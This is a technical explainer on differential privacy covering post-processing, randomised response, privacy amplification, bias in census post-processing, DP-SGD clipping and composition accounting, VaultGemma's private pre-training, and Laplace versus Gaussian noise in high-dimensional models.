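Thresholding at 0.5 lowers ε but does not make guessing harder for this attacker, who would have used that threshold anyway. Thresholding at 0 makes guessing harder on average but leaves ε at 1, because every noisy number below 0 already had a privacy loss of 1.

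Comparing error rates across all possible tests gives a fuller picture than ε alone. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, consider every combination of false-alarm and missed-detection rates that an attacker could achieve in telling D from D′. Post-processing can remove combinations from this set but cannot add any. The converse follows from a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1953. In the form used in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (2019), one pair of distributions is at least as hard to tell apart as another at every false-alarm rate if and only if some random post-processing turns the easier pair into the harder one.

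### Simulating any pure private mechanism with randomised response

Randomised response allows an attacker every combination of error rates that ε-differential privacy permits. Kairouz and colleagues use Blackwell's theorem to show that, for any two neighbouring datasets, post-processing randomised response can reproduce the output distribution of any mechanism with the same ε.

For pure differential privacy, we can write the simulation down. Let P and P′ be the distributions of M's output on D and D′. Randomised response reports D or D′, truthfully with the usual probability e^ε/(1+e^ε). The simulator sees only this report. It draws an output from Q if the report names D, and from Q′ if the report names D′, where

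Q(o) = (e^ε·P(o) − P′(o)) / (e^ε − 1)

Q′(o) = (e^ε·P′(o) − P(o)) / (e^ε − 1).

Both add up to 1. They are never negative because P′(o) ≤ e^ε·P(o) and P(o) ≤ e^ε·P′(o), which is exactly what pure differential privacy requires. If the true dataset is D, the simulator's output has the distribution

(e^ε·Q + Q′) / (1 + e^ε) = P,

and by symmetry it has the distribution P′ if the true dataset is D′. In the Laplace example above, a report of "0" leads the simulator to draw a number below 1, and a report of "1" leads it to draw a number above 0. The mixture of the two reproduces the Laplace noise exactly.

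This explains why no encoding of a yes/no label with Laplace noise beat randomised response in the earlier comparison. Each noisy encoding is equivalent to a post-processed randomised response, so guessing from it cannot be more accurate than guessing from the response. Kairouz and colleagues extend this to several parties who each hold one secret bit and want to compute a function of all the bits. Applying randomised response once to each bit gives the best possible accuracy, even among protocols that let the parties exchange messages back and forth.

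Each simulator is built for a specific pair D and D′, so randomised response cannot replace gradient perturbation in practice. The converse is mainly useful in proofs, because anything that holds for every post-processing of randomised response holds for every pure private mechanism. For example, it reduces the question of how privacy losses add up to a calculation about repeated randomised response.

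For approximate differential privacy, Kairouz and colleagues use a version of randomised response that reveals the true dataset with probability δ. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) constructs an explicit simulator for this case. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) extends the version for pure differential privacy to interactive mechanisms, which answer a series of questions, and *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* (2022) takes the same approach to approximate privacy.

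### When random post-processing strengthens privacy

Further randomness after the private output can reduce ε if it blurs the differences between all possible inputs. Balle, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms*, give several conditions for this. The strongest, called ultra-mixing, has a parameter γ between 0 and 1. It requires that, for any two inputs to the random map, each output be at least 1 − γ times as likely under one input as under the other. Pure privacy with parameter ε then improves to

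ε′ = ln(1 + γ(e^ε − 1)).

Applying randomised response twice, with ε = 1 each time, satisfies the condition with γ = 0.63, and the formula gives ε′ = 0.74. The true value is 0.43, because the second round of flips leaves 60.7% of answers truthful.

A weaker condition covers maps that, with probability 1 − γ, ignore their input and draw from a fixed distribution instead. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.5, the bound falls to ε′ = 0.62, but only with a slack of δ′ = 0.16. The slack is necessary because the replacement values may differ so much from real outputs that a recipient could recognise the real ones, which still have their full privacy loss. The weakest conditions that Balle and colleagues consider improve only δ, so they don't strengthen a pure guarantee, where δ is already 0.

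Adding noise to a number fails all of these conditions if the number can be arbitrarily large, because two inputs that are far enough apart remain easy to distinguish. The noise may still improve privacy when the inputs on neighbouring datasets are close together. Adding Gaussian noise to an output that already contains Gaussian noise gives the same privacy as adding Gaussian noise once, with a variance equal to the sum of the two variances.

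If Laplace noise is added twice, with scales b₁ and b₂, Balle and colleagues show that the result cannot satisfy pure differential privacy with any parameter below Δ₁/max(b₁, b₂), which the larger noise achieves alone. Adding a second round of noise at the same scale b therefore doubles the variance without improving ε. Far from the centre, the density of the combined noise still falls by nearly a factor of e over each distance b, so the privacy loss in the tails approaches its old maximum. Near the centre, the loss does shrink. With Δ₁ = b = 1 and true values of 0 and 1, it drops from 1 to 0.31 at an output of 0. Rényi differential privacy, a relaxed definition based on a weighted average of the loss instead of its maximum, reflects this improvement.

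Balle and colleagues apply the idea to a training run that uses each record once, adds Gaussian noise at every step and publishes only the final parameters. Each later step randomly post-processes the output of the earlier ones, so records used early receive more protection. Feldman and colleagues had earlier shown that, for smooth convex loss functions, a record's Rényi privacy loss is inversely proportional to the number of steps after it is used. Balle and colleagues prove that it falls much faster when the loss functions are also strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. On such functions, each step pulls any two possible models closer together.

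If every step shrinks distances by 1%, the privacy loss for a record used 1,000 steps before the end is more than 20,000 times lower than the earlier rate would give. Extra steps on public data extend the benefit to the last few records. However, the proof does not cover deep networks, whose loss functions are not convex, and the benefit disappears if the trainer publishes every intermediate model.

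### Accuracy, bias and fairness

The theorem does not cover accuracy. Post-processing can improve an output by using public facts, such as the patient's known features, but it cannot restore what the noise has hidden. The earlier three-coordinate gradient has a squared length of at most 3, while Laplace noise of scale 3 adds an expected squared error of 54. Balle and colleagues discuss shrinking a noisy output towards zero to reduce its error. Here the best fixed multiplier is about 0.05, which lowers the worst-case expected error to 2.8. Always publishing zero, regardless of the data, would give an error of at most 3, so very little of the improvement comes from the gradient itself. Multiplying every noisy gradient by 0.05 is the same as using a smaller learning rate.

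Some post-processing introduces bias. The Adam optimiser divides each gradient coordinate by the square root of a running average of its squares. Noise of scale 3 adds 18 to the expected square of a coordinate, while the true square is at most 1, so the divisor reflects mostly the noise.

Replacing negative counts with 0 causes a similar problem in published statistics. If the true count is 0 and the noise has scale 1, the average result after replacement is 0.5. No individual count becomes less accurate, because 0 is always closer to the truth than a negative number. But across 1,000 empty categories, the total is too high by 500 on average. Without the replacement, the errors would mostly cancel, and the total would have a standard deviation of about 45.

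Zhu, Van Hentenryck and Fioretto (2020), in *Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy*, study this effect in census tables. They move the noisy counts to the nearest set of numbers that satisfies known constraints, such as county populations adding up to a public state total. The total must already be public, because using an exact total from the confidential records would break the theorem's premise. If negative counts are allowed, this adjustment introduces no bias, because each pattern of noise is as likely as its negative and the two adjusted errors cancel.

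The adjustment also lowers the variance of each count to 1 − 1/n of its original value, where n is the number of counties, so it helps small groups of counties most. With noise of scale 10, the variance is 186.67 for Arizona's 15 counties and 199.21 for Texas's 254, a difference of about 6%.

Also requiring the counts to be non-negative introduces bias, but the bias shrinks quickly as the counts grow. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues for New Mexico, where the smallest county count is 348, noise of scale 5 produced a bias of 0.06, below their theoretical limit of 0.29.

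*Post-processing of Differentially Private Data* (Zhu, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck, 2022) also proves that requiring non-negative counts with a fixed total biases areas unequally unless all the true counts are the same. On average, the smallest areas gain the most and the largest lose the most. For household counts in Hawaii's five counties, with Laplace noise of scale 10, the gap was only about 0.02 of a household.

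The effect can matter more when many small counts determine how an agency divides money. A simulation in the same paper covered a US programme that distributes about $6.5 billion among more than 16,000 school districts according to the number of children in poor families. Setting negative counts to zero before applying the funding formula cost the largest district, in Los Angeles, up to $99,000. That is a real loss for the district, though less than 0.002% of the programme's funding.

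The proposed remedy is to apply the formula to the noisy counts, including negative ones, and then adjust the resulting shares so that none is negative. In simulations, this reduced the unfairness by up to a factor of ten. It requires the statistical agency to publish its noisy counts before correcting them. Publishing them causes no further privacy loss, because the guarantee already covers those counts.

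## Adding noise to per-example gradients, from one update to a full training run

A noisy gradient needs no further protection, but a training run computes thousands of gradients from the same data. The privacy guarantee for a whole DP-SGD run depends on each update's privacy loss and how these losses add up.

### One private update

Each update of DP-SGD goes as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of examples.
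2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss on each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), so that its norm is at most C.
4. Add the clipped gradients together.
5. Add noise to the sum once, with a fresh random number for each coordinate.
6. Divide by a fixed number B, the intended batch size.
7. Pass the result to the optimiser, which updates the parameters.

If the optimiser is plain gradient descent, the update is

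θ_new = θ_old − (η/B) · ( Σᵢ clip(gᵢ) + Z ),

where Z is the noise. Clipping shortens a long gradient without changing its direction and leaves a short one alone. The norm has to suit the noise: C limits the ℓ1 norm for Laplace noise and the ℓ2 norm for Gaussian noise.

Removing one example from the batch takes one clipped gradient out of the sum, so the sum moves by at most C. Replacing an example swaps one clipped gradient for another, so by the triangle inequality the sum moves by at most 2C. It moves by exactly 2C if the two gradients have norm C and point in opposite directions. The sensitivity of the sum is therefore C under add/remove and 2C under replace-one, whatever the model or loss function.

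Ordinary deep learning also clips gradients to keep training stable, but the ICLR Blogposts tutorial points out that it usually clips the average gradient of the batch. This limits the length of the update but not the influence of one example. Suppose 999 gradients are zero and one has length 5,000. The average has length 5, and clipping it to 1 leaves an update of length 1. Without the unusual example the update would be 0, so that one example moves it by the full threshold. If each gradient were clipped to 1 before averaging, the same example would move the average by only 0.001. Clipping the average would therefore require 1,000 times as much noise.

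The divisor B must not depend on who is in the batch. If training divided by the actual number of examples, m, removing a person would also change the weight of everyone else's gradient, and the mean could move by up to 2C/m instead of C/m. With a fixed B, the division is post-processing.

With an ℓ1 threshold of C = 1, a privacy parameter of ε = 0.1 for the step, and add/remove neighbours, for example, the Laplace scale is C/ε = 10 on each coordinate of the sum. Dividing by B = 1,000 gives noise of scale 0.01 on each coordinate of the mean, with a standard deviation of 0.014. The patient from the earlier example has features 0.5 and −0.8 and a predicted probability of 0.7. If the patient returned to hospital, the gradient is (−0.15, 0.24, −0.30). Its ℓ1 norm is 0.69, so clipping leaves it unchanged. If the patient did not return, the gradient is (0.35, −0.56, 0.70), with norm 1.61, and clipping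 shrinks it to (0.22, −0.35, 0.43). In both cases, the patient changes the mean by at most 0.001 in ℓ1 norm. Under replace-one, the two noise scales double to 20 and 0.02.

### Noise on the sum or on every gradient

Adding noise to the sum requires a trusted party who sees the raw gradients. Without one, each person can add noise to their own gradient before sending it, which gives local differential privacy. The recipient sees each noisy gradient on its own, so the noise must hide the difference between any two gradients a person might have, which can be as large as 2C. In the worked example, every gradient needs Laplace noise of scale 20.

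The mean of 1,000 such gradients has noise with a standard deviation of 0.89 in each coordinate. No coordinate of the true mean can exceed 1, so one update contains almost no information. Adding noise to the sum instead gives the same replace-one guarantee, but the noise in the mean has a standard deviation of only 0.028, which is √1,000, or about 32, times smaller. Local privacy would need a million people to reach that noise level. If the trainer already holds the raw data, adding full noise to every gradient therefore does not strengthen the formal guarantee for the released model.

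Local noise can still be worthwhile when people do not trust the server. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Online Local Private Learning with SGD* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) considers people who arrive one at a time, such as patients entering a hospital. Each person sends one noisy gradient, and the server updates the model and never returns to that person's data. Each record affects only one noisy gradient, so privacy losses do not add up across people, and the guarantee for the whole run is the largest ε that any individual chose.

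### The bias that clipping introduces

Noise has mean zero, so its effects tend to cancel over many steps. Clipping has a systematic effect because it shrinks large gradients and leaves small ones unchanged.

Suppose every patient in a dataset has the features 0.5 and −0.8, and 70% of them return to hospital. The best prediction is then p = 0.7. Each patient who returned contributes a gradient that pushes p up, with an ℓ1 norm of 2.3(1 − p), and each of the others contributes one that pushes p down, with a norm of 2.3p. These balance at p = 0.7, because 0.7 × 0.69 = 0.3 × 1.61. Clipping at a threshold of 1 shortens only the gradients of the patients who did not return, so the upward push is now larger. Training raises p until 0.7 × 2.3(1 − p) = 0.3 × 1, at about p = 0.81.

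| Clipping threshold C | Prediction at which training settles | Laplace scale on the sum at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 10 |
| 1.61 | 0.70 | 16.1 |

The table leaves out the random error from the noise. More patients or more training steps would reduce that error but would not correct the prediction.

Shi and colleagues observed the same kind of error in simulated logistic regressions, where clipping produced estimates that were too high on average over 100 repetitions. They prefer Mallows weights, which reduce the influence of examples with extreme features. These weights don't depend on the label, so they shrink the gradients for both labels by the same factor and preserve the balance between them. But the method requires a known limit on the size of the weighted gradients, which deep networks generally lack.

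To handle examples that produce extremely large gradients, earlier convergence proofs let the clipping threshold C rise with the planned number of steps, so that clipping gradually did less harm. Private training would then need more noise for longer runs. *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues, 2025) keeps C fixed and shows that training still converges with high probability, though only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, for smooth losses that may or may not be convex. Clipping bias and privacy noise both widen this neighbourhood, and raising C reduces the bias but increases the noise.

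Vatan Khah and colleagues give up exact convergence to obtain a faster rate for convex losses. The distance to the neighbourhood shrinks like 1/√K after K steps, apart from logarithmic factors. The earlier rate was 1/K^(1/3) if the gradients vary so much that only their 1.5th moment is finite. For a million steps, 1/√K is 0.001 and 1/K^(1/3) is 0.01.

The theory does not determine which C to use. A common approach is to train once without privacy and choose C based on the gradient norms. In the small image classifier of the ICLR Blogposts tutorial, 95% of the norms were below about 32, so C was set to 30. This trial run also uses the private data, so a complete privacy guarantee has to include its privacy loss.

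### Why the next gradient costs more

The optimiser only post-processes noisy gradients, but computing each new gradient means reading the private data again. The new gradient also depends on the earlier noisy gradients, which determine the current model parameters.

Let o₁, …, o_T be the noisy gradients of T steps. On dataset D, the density of the whole sequence is

p_D(o₁) · p_D(o₂ | o₁) · … · p_D(o_T | o₁, …, o_{T−1}).

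Once we fix the earlier outputs, the model at step t is the same for D and D′. Each step is then an ordinary private release, with a privacy loss of at most ε. Dividing the density for D by the one for D′ and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

total privacy loss = Σ_t ln( p_D(o_t | o₁, …, o_{t−1}) / p_D′(o_t | o₁, …, o_{t−1}) ) ≤ Tε.

Under basic composition, the ε values of the individual steps add up. The final weights are a function of the noisy gradients, so they have the same overall guarantee. If every step uses all 1,000 records in a dataset, 1,000 steps at ε = 0.1 give a total of ε = 100, which is no useful protection.

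However, a total loss near 100 is extremely unlikely. Kairouz and colleagues showed that randomised response is the worst case for pure differential privacy. With ε = 0.1, its loss is +0.1 in 52.5% of cases and −0.1 in the rest, so most of the losses cancel. Over 1,000 steps, the total has a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 3.2. It reaches 100 only if the loss is +0.1 at every step, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁸⁰. A pure differential privacy guarantee must cover even that case, but approximate differential privacy allows it to be included in δ.

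Advanced composition makes use of this. If each of T steps satisfies approximate differential privacy with parameters ε and δ, then for any δ′ between 0 and 1 the whole run satisfies it with

ε_total = ε·√(2T·ln(1/δ′)) + Tε(e^ε − 1) and δ_total = Tδ + δ′.

The square-root term accounts for random fluctuations in the privacy loss, and the other term accounts for the average loss. With δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the total privacy loss over the 1,000 steps is now ε = 27.1. The improvement is proportionally greater when the loss per step is smaller. At ε = 0.01 per step, the total over 1,000 steps is 1.76, compared with 10 under basic composition.

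### Random batches

So far every record has taken part in every step. Now suppose the dataset has 100,000 records, and each one enters a batch independently with probability q = 0.01. The expected batch size is still 1,000, but a given person is absent from 99% of the batches.

To see how this helps, fix which of the other records are in the batch. Let P be the distribution of the noisy gradient without the extra person, and P′ the distribution with that person in the batch. If the person is in the dataset, the output has the distribution (1 − q)P + qP′. Since P′ is at most e^ε times P, the ratio to P is at most 1 + q(e^ε − 1), and the privacy parameter for the step falls to

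ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

The same bound holds for the ratio in the other direction. For ε = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the step's privacy loss is about 0.00105, roughly 1% of its former value.

| 1,000 steps with Laplace scale 10 on the sum | Total ε, basic composition | Total ε, advanced composition (δ = 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| Every record in every step | 100 | 27.1 |
| Each record in 1% of steps, at random | 1.05 | 0.18 |

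A larger dataset thus gives much stronger privacy for the same noise on each update. Between the two rows, it turns a useless guarantee into a strong one. This improvement depends on keeping the batches secret. If an observer learns that a person was in a particular batch, that person's guarantee for that step weakens to the full ε of 0.1. The formula also assumes independent draws, but training code often uses a simpler method.

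### Moments accounting

Advanced composition uses only the ε and δ of each step. Gaussian noise allows a more precise calculation because the full distribution of its privacy loss is known. If one record moves a sum by Δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the privacy loss is normally distributed with mean Δ²/(2σ²) and variance Δ²/σ². The sum of the losses over successive steps is also normally distributed.

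*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) introduced the moments accountant, a method that also handles random batches. For a positive number λ, the accountant bounds the average of exp(λ × privacy loss) at each step. Large losses dominate this average. The bounds multiply from step to step, so their logarithms add. After the last step, Markov's inequality converts the total into a bound on the probability that the total loss exceeds ε. The accountant tries many values of λ and keeps the one that gives the best guarantee. Rényi differential privacy expresses the same calculation with α = λ + 1.

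Suppose every record takes part in all 1,000 steps, and the noise has a standard deviation 100 times the sensitivity. The total loss then has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.32. With δ = 10⁻⁶ for the whole run, the three ways of counting give very different results:

| Method | Total ε |
|---|---|
| Basic composition | 65 |
| Advanced composition | 16 |
| Moments accounting | 1.7 |

The training run is identical in all three rows. The rows for basic and advanced composition use the textbook formula for a single Gaussian step, which is somewhat loose. An exact value for that step would lower the advanced composition figure to about 11, which is still more than six times the moments accounting result.

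For random batches, Abadi and colleagues give an example with noise of 4 times the clipping threshold, a sampling rate of 1% and 10,000 steps. The moments accountant gives ε = 1.25 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Newer software often computes the distribution of the total privacy loss numerically, which gives an even tighter bound.

### When only the final weights are public

All these methods protect against an observer who sees every noisy gradient, so the trainer can publish every intermediate model without weakening the privacy guarantee. Many trainers publish only the last model, in which case the noise added in later steps helps hide the earlier gradients. Balle and colleagues quantified this benefit for strongly convex losses and a single pass through the data.

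*Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (Watkins and Arora, 2026) reviews later results for runs that use the data repeatedly. Altschuler and colleagues showed that the privacy loss stops growing after a certain number of steps if the loss function is smooth and convex and training keeps the weights within a bounded region. These results do not apply directly to DP-SGD, because clipped gradients are generally not the gradients of any convex loss.

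Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, removed the convexity requirement. Their version of DP-SGD moves the weights back into a bounded region after every step. For a chosen ε and a sampling rate p, they prove that after any number of steps

δ ≤ pθ / (1 − (1 − p)θ),

where θ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the width of the region relative to the noise. The bound is finite, but often too large to be useful. With p = 0.001, θ = 0.5 gives δ of about 0.001, and θ = 0.99 gives 0.09. A δ of 10⁻⁶ would require θ to be about 0.001, which means a very narrow region or a great deal of noise. For deep networks, trainers still generally rely on composition.

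Simpler models can be trained with much less randomness if the intermediate steps are hidden. Watkins and Arora draw one Gaussian vector z before training and add it to the gradient at every step. They prove a guarantee for the final weights of regularised models such as logistic regression, without composing the steps. Publishing the intermediate models would invalidate the guarantee, because subtracting one noisy gradient from the next cancels z and leaves the exact difference between two true gradients.

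Even a guarantee for the final weights alone covers more than some services release. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that DP-SGD protects against someone who holds the weights, while users of a deployed language model usually see only its outputs. A company that keeps its weights secret may therefore add more noise than it needs. But if the weights are later leaked or published, a guarantee that covers them still holds.

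### From linear models to deep networks

Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate (2013) added noise to the updates of stochastic gradient descent for linear classifiers. They assumed that gradients were bounded, so they did not need to clip them. They also used each record in only one batch, so they did not have to add up its privacy loss over several steps. Updates from single examples were very erratic, but moderately larger batches improved the results considerably.

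*Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014) showed how to use the same records many times. At each step, the algorithm picks one record at random, multiplies its gradient by the number of records n, adds Gaussian noise and updates the weights with the result, keeping them within a bounded region. It takes about n² steps, and the privacy proof combines random sampling with advanced composition. For convex losses, the total loss over the dataset ends up about √d/ε above the minimum, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters. The best earlier bound for losses that need not be smooth was larger by a factor of about √n. A matching lower bound shows that no private algorithm can do substantially better in general.

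With pure differential privacy, the best possible excess is about d/ε, which for 10,000 parameters is 100 times √d/ε. Bassily and colleagues reached this optimum by sampling the weights from a suitable distribution rather than by noisy gradient descent, which seemed to need advanced composition to run for enough steps. Their gradient algorithm was also of limited practical use, since it would need ten billion steps for a dataset of 100,000 records.

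Abadi and colleagues brought the method to neural networks. They clipped gradients instead of assuming they were bounded, used batches instead of single records, and kept the total noise manageable with the moments accountant. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their networks reached 97% accuracy at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5, compared with 98.3% without privacy. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, accuracy fell from 80% without privacy to 73% at ε = 8 and 67% at ε = 2. An earlier method reported 98% on MNIST, but it counted ε separately for each parameter, so the total ε for a whole network was far higher.

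DP-SGD has since become a standard tool. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) names Google and Meta among the companies that use it, and Meta publishes Opacus, a free implementation.

### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. With one billion parameters, it was then the largest open-weight language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. In September 2026, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* still used it as its example of private pre-training.

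*VaultGemma* (2025), a technical report, states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments the model reads. Training took 100,000 steps, with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and Gaussian noise whose standard deviation was 0.614 times the clipping threshold.

The noise on the sum is therefore smaller than the largest contribution one sequence can make. If every sequence were included in a step, that step alone would have an ε of roughly 12. Random sampling makes the guarantee much stronger. The training data contain 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so a given sequence has only a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering each batch and appears about four times in the whole run.

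Training needs huge batches because the model has so many parameters. Noise in a billion coordinates adds up to a vector about 19,000 times as long as the clipping threshold. Dividing by the batch size of 517,989 reduces this to 0.04 times the threshold. With a batch of 1,000, the noise would be 19 times as long as the largest possible average gradient.

Such a batch does not fit in memory, even on the 2,048 chips that Google used, so the software splits it into 64 portions and adds a share of the noise to each. This is equivalent to adding all the noise once, because a sum of independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian. A sum of Laplace variables is not a Laplace variable, so splitting Laplace noise this way would need a different proof.

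The loss of accuracy is substantial:

| Benchmark (score in %) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing a description) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a text) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

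The VaultGemma team compares the model's usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. Factual recall drops most in this table, as expected, because the privacy guarantee limits the influence of each sequence, which makes a fact that appears in only a few sequences hard to learn. Gemma 3 also used a newer training recipe, so privacy may not account for the whole gap between the two models. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* compares VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which had the same training data but is about twice as large, so neither comparison isolates the effect of privacy.

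In return, the model showed no sign of verbatim memorisation. When the team gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, it never produced the next 50, even approximately. Every non-private Gemma model in the comparison reproduced some of its training text.

The guarantee can be much weaker for a whole document than for a single sequence. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. If a short document appears in seven sequences, the combined parameters rise to ε = 14 and δ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵. Longer documents may also extend over several sequences. The stated δ for one sequence is slightly larger than one divided by the number of sequences, although the usual advice is to stay far below that value. This leaves little margin, though with Gaussian noise it does not mean that training publishes some sequences outright.

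Private pre-training is also less stable and requires much larger batches and more computation, according to Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement. To plan the run, the team fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the final loss from the model size, the number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. The predicted loss was within 1% of the actual loss.

### Private fine-tuning of larger models

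Most private training of language models starts from a model that someone else trained without privacy. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) fine-tuned five models of up to 14 billion parameters at ε = 1, 5 and 10, and found that the generated text became worse. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* used low-rank adaptation on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. This technique freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, so far fewer coordinates need noise.

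Companies have practical reasons to prefer fine-tuning. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) fine-tunes a code-completion model on a user's or a project's own files. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presents JAX Privacy, the library behind VaultGemma, as a tool for fine-tuning on a firm's proprietary data.

The usual guarantee is weaker than VaultGemma's. According to *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), researchers commonly report private fine-tuning at ε = 8, where the odds on a well-informed guess may grow by a factor of almost 3,000. The guarantee in that study covers a single prompt and everything the model generates from it during training. For a person who contributed three prompts, ε rises to 24.

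Fine-tuning with DP-SGD also leaves the base model's training data unprotected. If the base model has memorised someone's address, private fine-tuning does not remove it. The VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, especially when anyone can download the weights and search them for memorised text.

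## Laplace or Gaussian noise when the model has many parameters

VaultGemma and most other privately trained networks use Gaussian noise, which gives only approximate differential privacy. Laplace noise would give pure differential privacy, but in a large model it would be too large for the gradient to remain useful. This is because Laplace noise is scaled to the ℓ1 norm of the change one example can make to the gradient, which is far larger than the ℓ2 norm used for Gaussian noise when the change is spread over many parameters.

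### Two lengths for the same gradient

Let x be a change in the gradient, with d coordinates. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that if we multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the products, the total is at most the product of the lists' Euclidean lengths. Applying it to |x₁|, …, |x_d| and a list of d ones gives

‖x‖₁ = Σᵢ |xᵢ|·1 ≤ √(Σᵢ xᵢ²) · √d = √d · ‖x‖₂.

The ℓ1 norm of a vector reaches its maximum of √d times the ℓ2 norm when all d coordinates have the same size. For example, a change of 0.001 in each of a million coordinates has an ℓ2 norm of 1 but an ℓ1 norm of 1,000. To hide this change with pure privacy at ε = 1, the Laplace mechanism must add noise to every coordinate with a scale of 1,000, or a standard deviation of 1,414.

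The textbook formula for Gaussian noise, σ = (Δ₂/ε)·√(2 ln(1.25/δ)), gives a standard deviation of 4.84 for the same change at δ = 10⁻⁵. That formula is somewhat loose. Wei, Bienstock and Polychroniadou (2026), in *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms*, use the exact relation

δ = Φ(Δ₂/(2σ) − εσ/Δ₂) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ₂/(2σ) − εσ/Δ₂),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Solving it for σ gives 3.73, so the Laplace noise is 379 times larger. Clipping in the ℓ1 norm does not help. A threshold of 1 would reduce the Laplace scale to 1, but it would also shrink this gradient by a factor of 1,000.

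The gap depends on how evenly the change is spread across coordinates. If only 100 coordinates change, the ℓ1 norm is at most 10 times the ℓ2 norm, however many parameters the model has. In the earlier table of age bands, adding a person changes one entry by 1, so both sensitivities are 1. Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 1.41, well below the 3.73 of Gaussian noise, and also gives the stronger guarantee. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) use such tables in *Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing* to argue that the poor accuracy of pure privacy is often a myth.

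Laplace noise can also have a smaller standard deviation than Gaussian noise when a change of ℓ2 norm 1 may point in any direction, if there are few coordinates. Its standard deviation is then √(2d), which is below the Gaussian's 3.73 for up to six coordinates. Neural network gradients have far more coordinates than that. If a gradient's coordinates looked like draws from a normal distribution, its ℓ1 norm would be about 0.8·√d times its ℓ2 norm, or 800 times for a million parameters.

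### Laplace noise under an approximate guarantee

In the example above, the privacy loss reaches its maximum only if the noise has the wrong sign in all million coordinates at once. An approximate guarantee can account for that event in δ.

Suppose one coordinate shifts by x and the noise has scale b. Averaged over the noise, the privacy loss is

x/b − 1 + e^(−x/b) ≈ x²/(2b²) when x is small compared with b.

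As x shrinks, the largest possible loss on a coordinate, x/b, falls in proportion to x, but the average loss falls in proportion to x² because positive and negative losses almost cancel. The noise is independent across coordinates, so the losses add up to a total with mean about ‖x‖₂²/(2b²) and variance about ‖x‖₂²/b². Gaussian noise with standard deviation b gives a privacy loss with about the same mean and variance. With a million parameters, the total loss under Laplace noise is also close to normal, because it is a sum of many small independent terms.

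For the evenly spread change, Laplace noise of scale 3.73 gives about ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The pure guarantee for the same noise is ε = 1,000/3.73 ≈ 268, which is worthless.

Laplace noise of scale b has a variance of 2b², so it still needs twice the variance of Gaussian noise. *Count on Your Elders* (2024) proves a more general result by treating each coordinate as a separate release and composing the releases. As long as ε is at most ln(1/δ), Laplace noise needs at most a constant factor more variance than Gaussian noise, and the factor approaches 2 as ε approaches 0. Systems that already use Laplace noise for a pure guarantee therefore also get an approximate guarantee with a smaller ε, without adding more noise.

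A change concentrated in a few coordinates is easier to hide. If the whole change of 1 falls on a single coordinate, noise of scale 3.73 keeps the privacy loss below 0.27 for every output. The privacy guarantee for training can't depend on this, because it must also cover examples whose gradients are spread evenly across coordinates.

### Lap2 and its worst-case gradient

In *LAP2*, Mohammady, Yang and colleagues (2026) train networks with ℓ2 clipping and Laplace noise. Their privacy accountant must use one bound that holds for every gradient of ℓ2 norm at most C, however its length is divided among the coordinates. It calculates the logarithm of each coordinate's moment (the average of exp(λ × privacy loss), described earlier) as a function of |xᵢ|, then adds these logarithms.

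To find the worst case, Mohammady and colleagues use majorisation, a way of comparing lists of numbers. One list weakly majorises another if, for every k, its k largest entries add up to at least as much as the other's. An increasing convex function, summed over the entries, is then at least as large for the first list. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the k largest coordinates of a clipped gradient add up to at most C√k. The list

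C, 0.41C, 0.32C, 0.27C, …, with i-th entry C(√i − √(i−1)),

has exactly these partial sums, so it majorises every clipped gradient. The accountant evaluates its sum on this one list.

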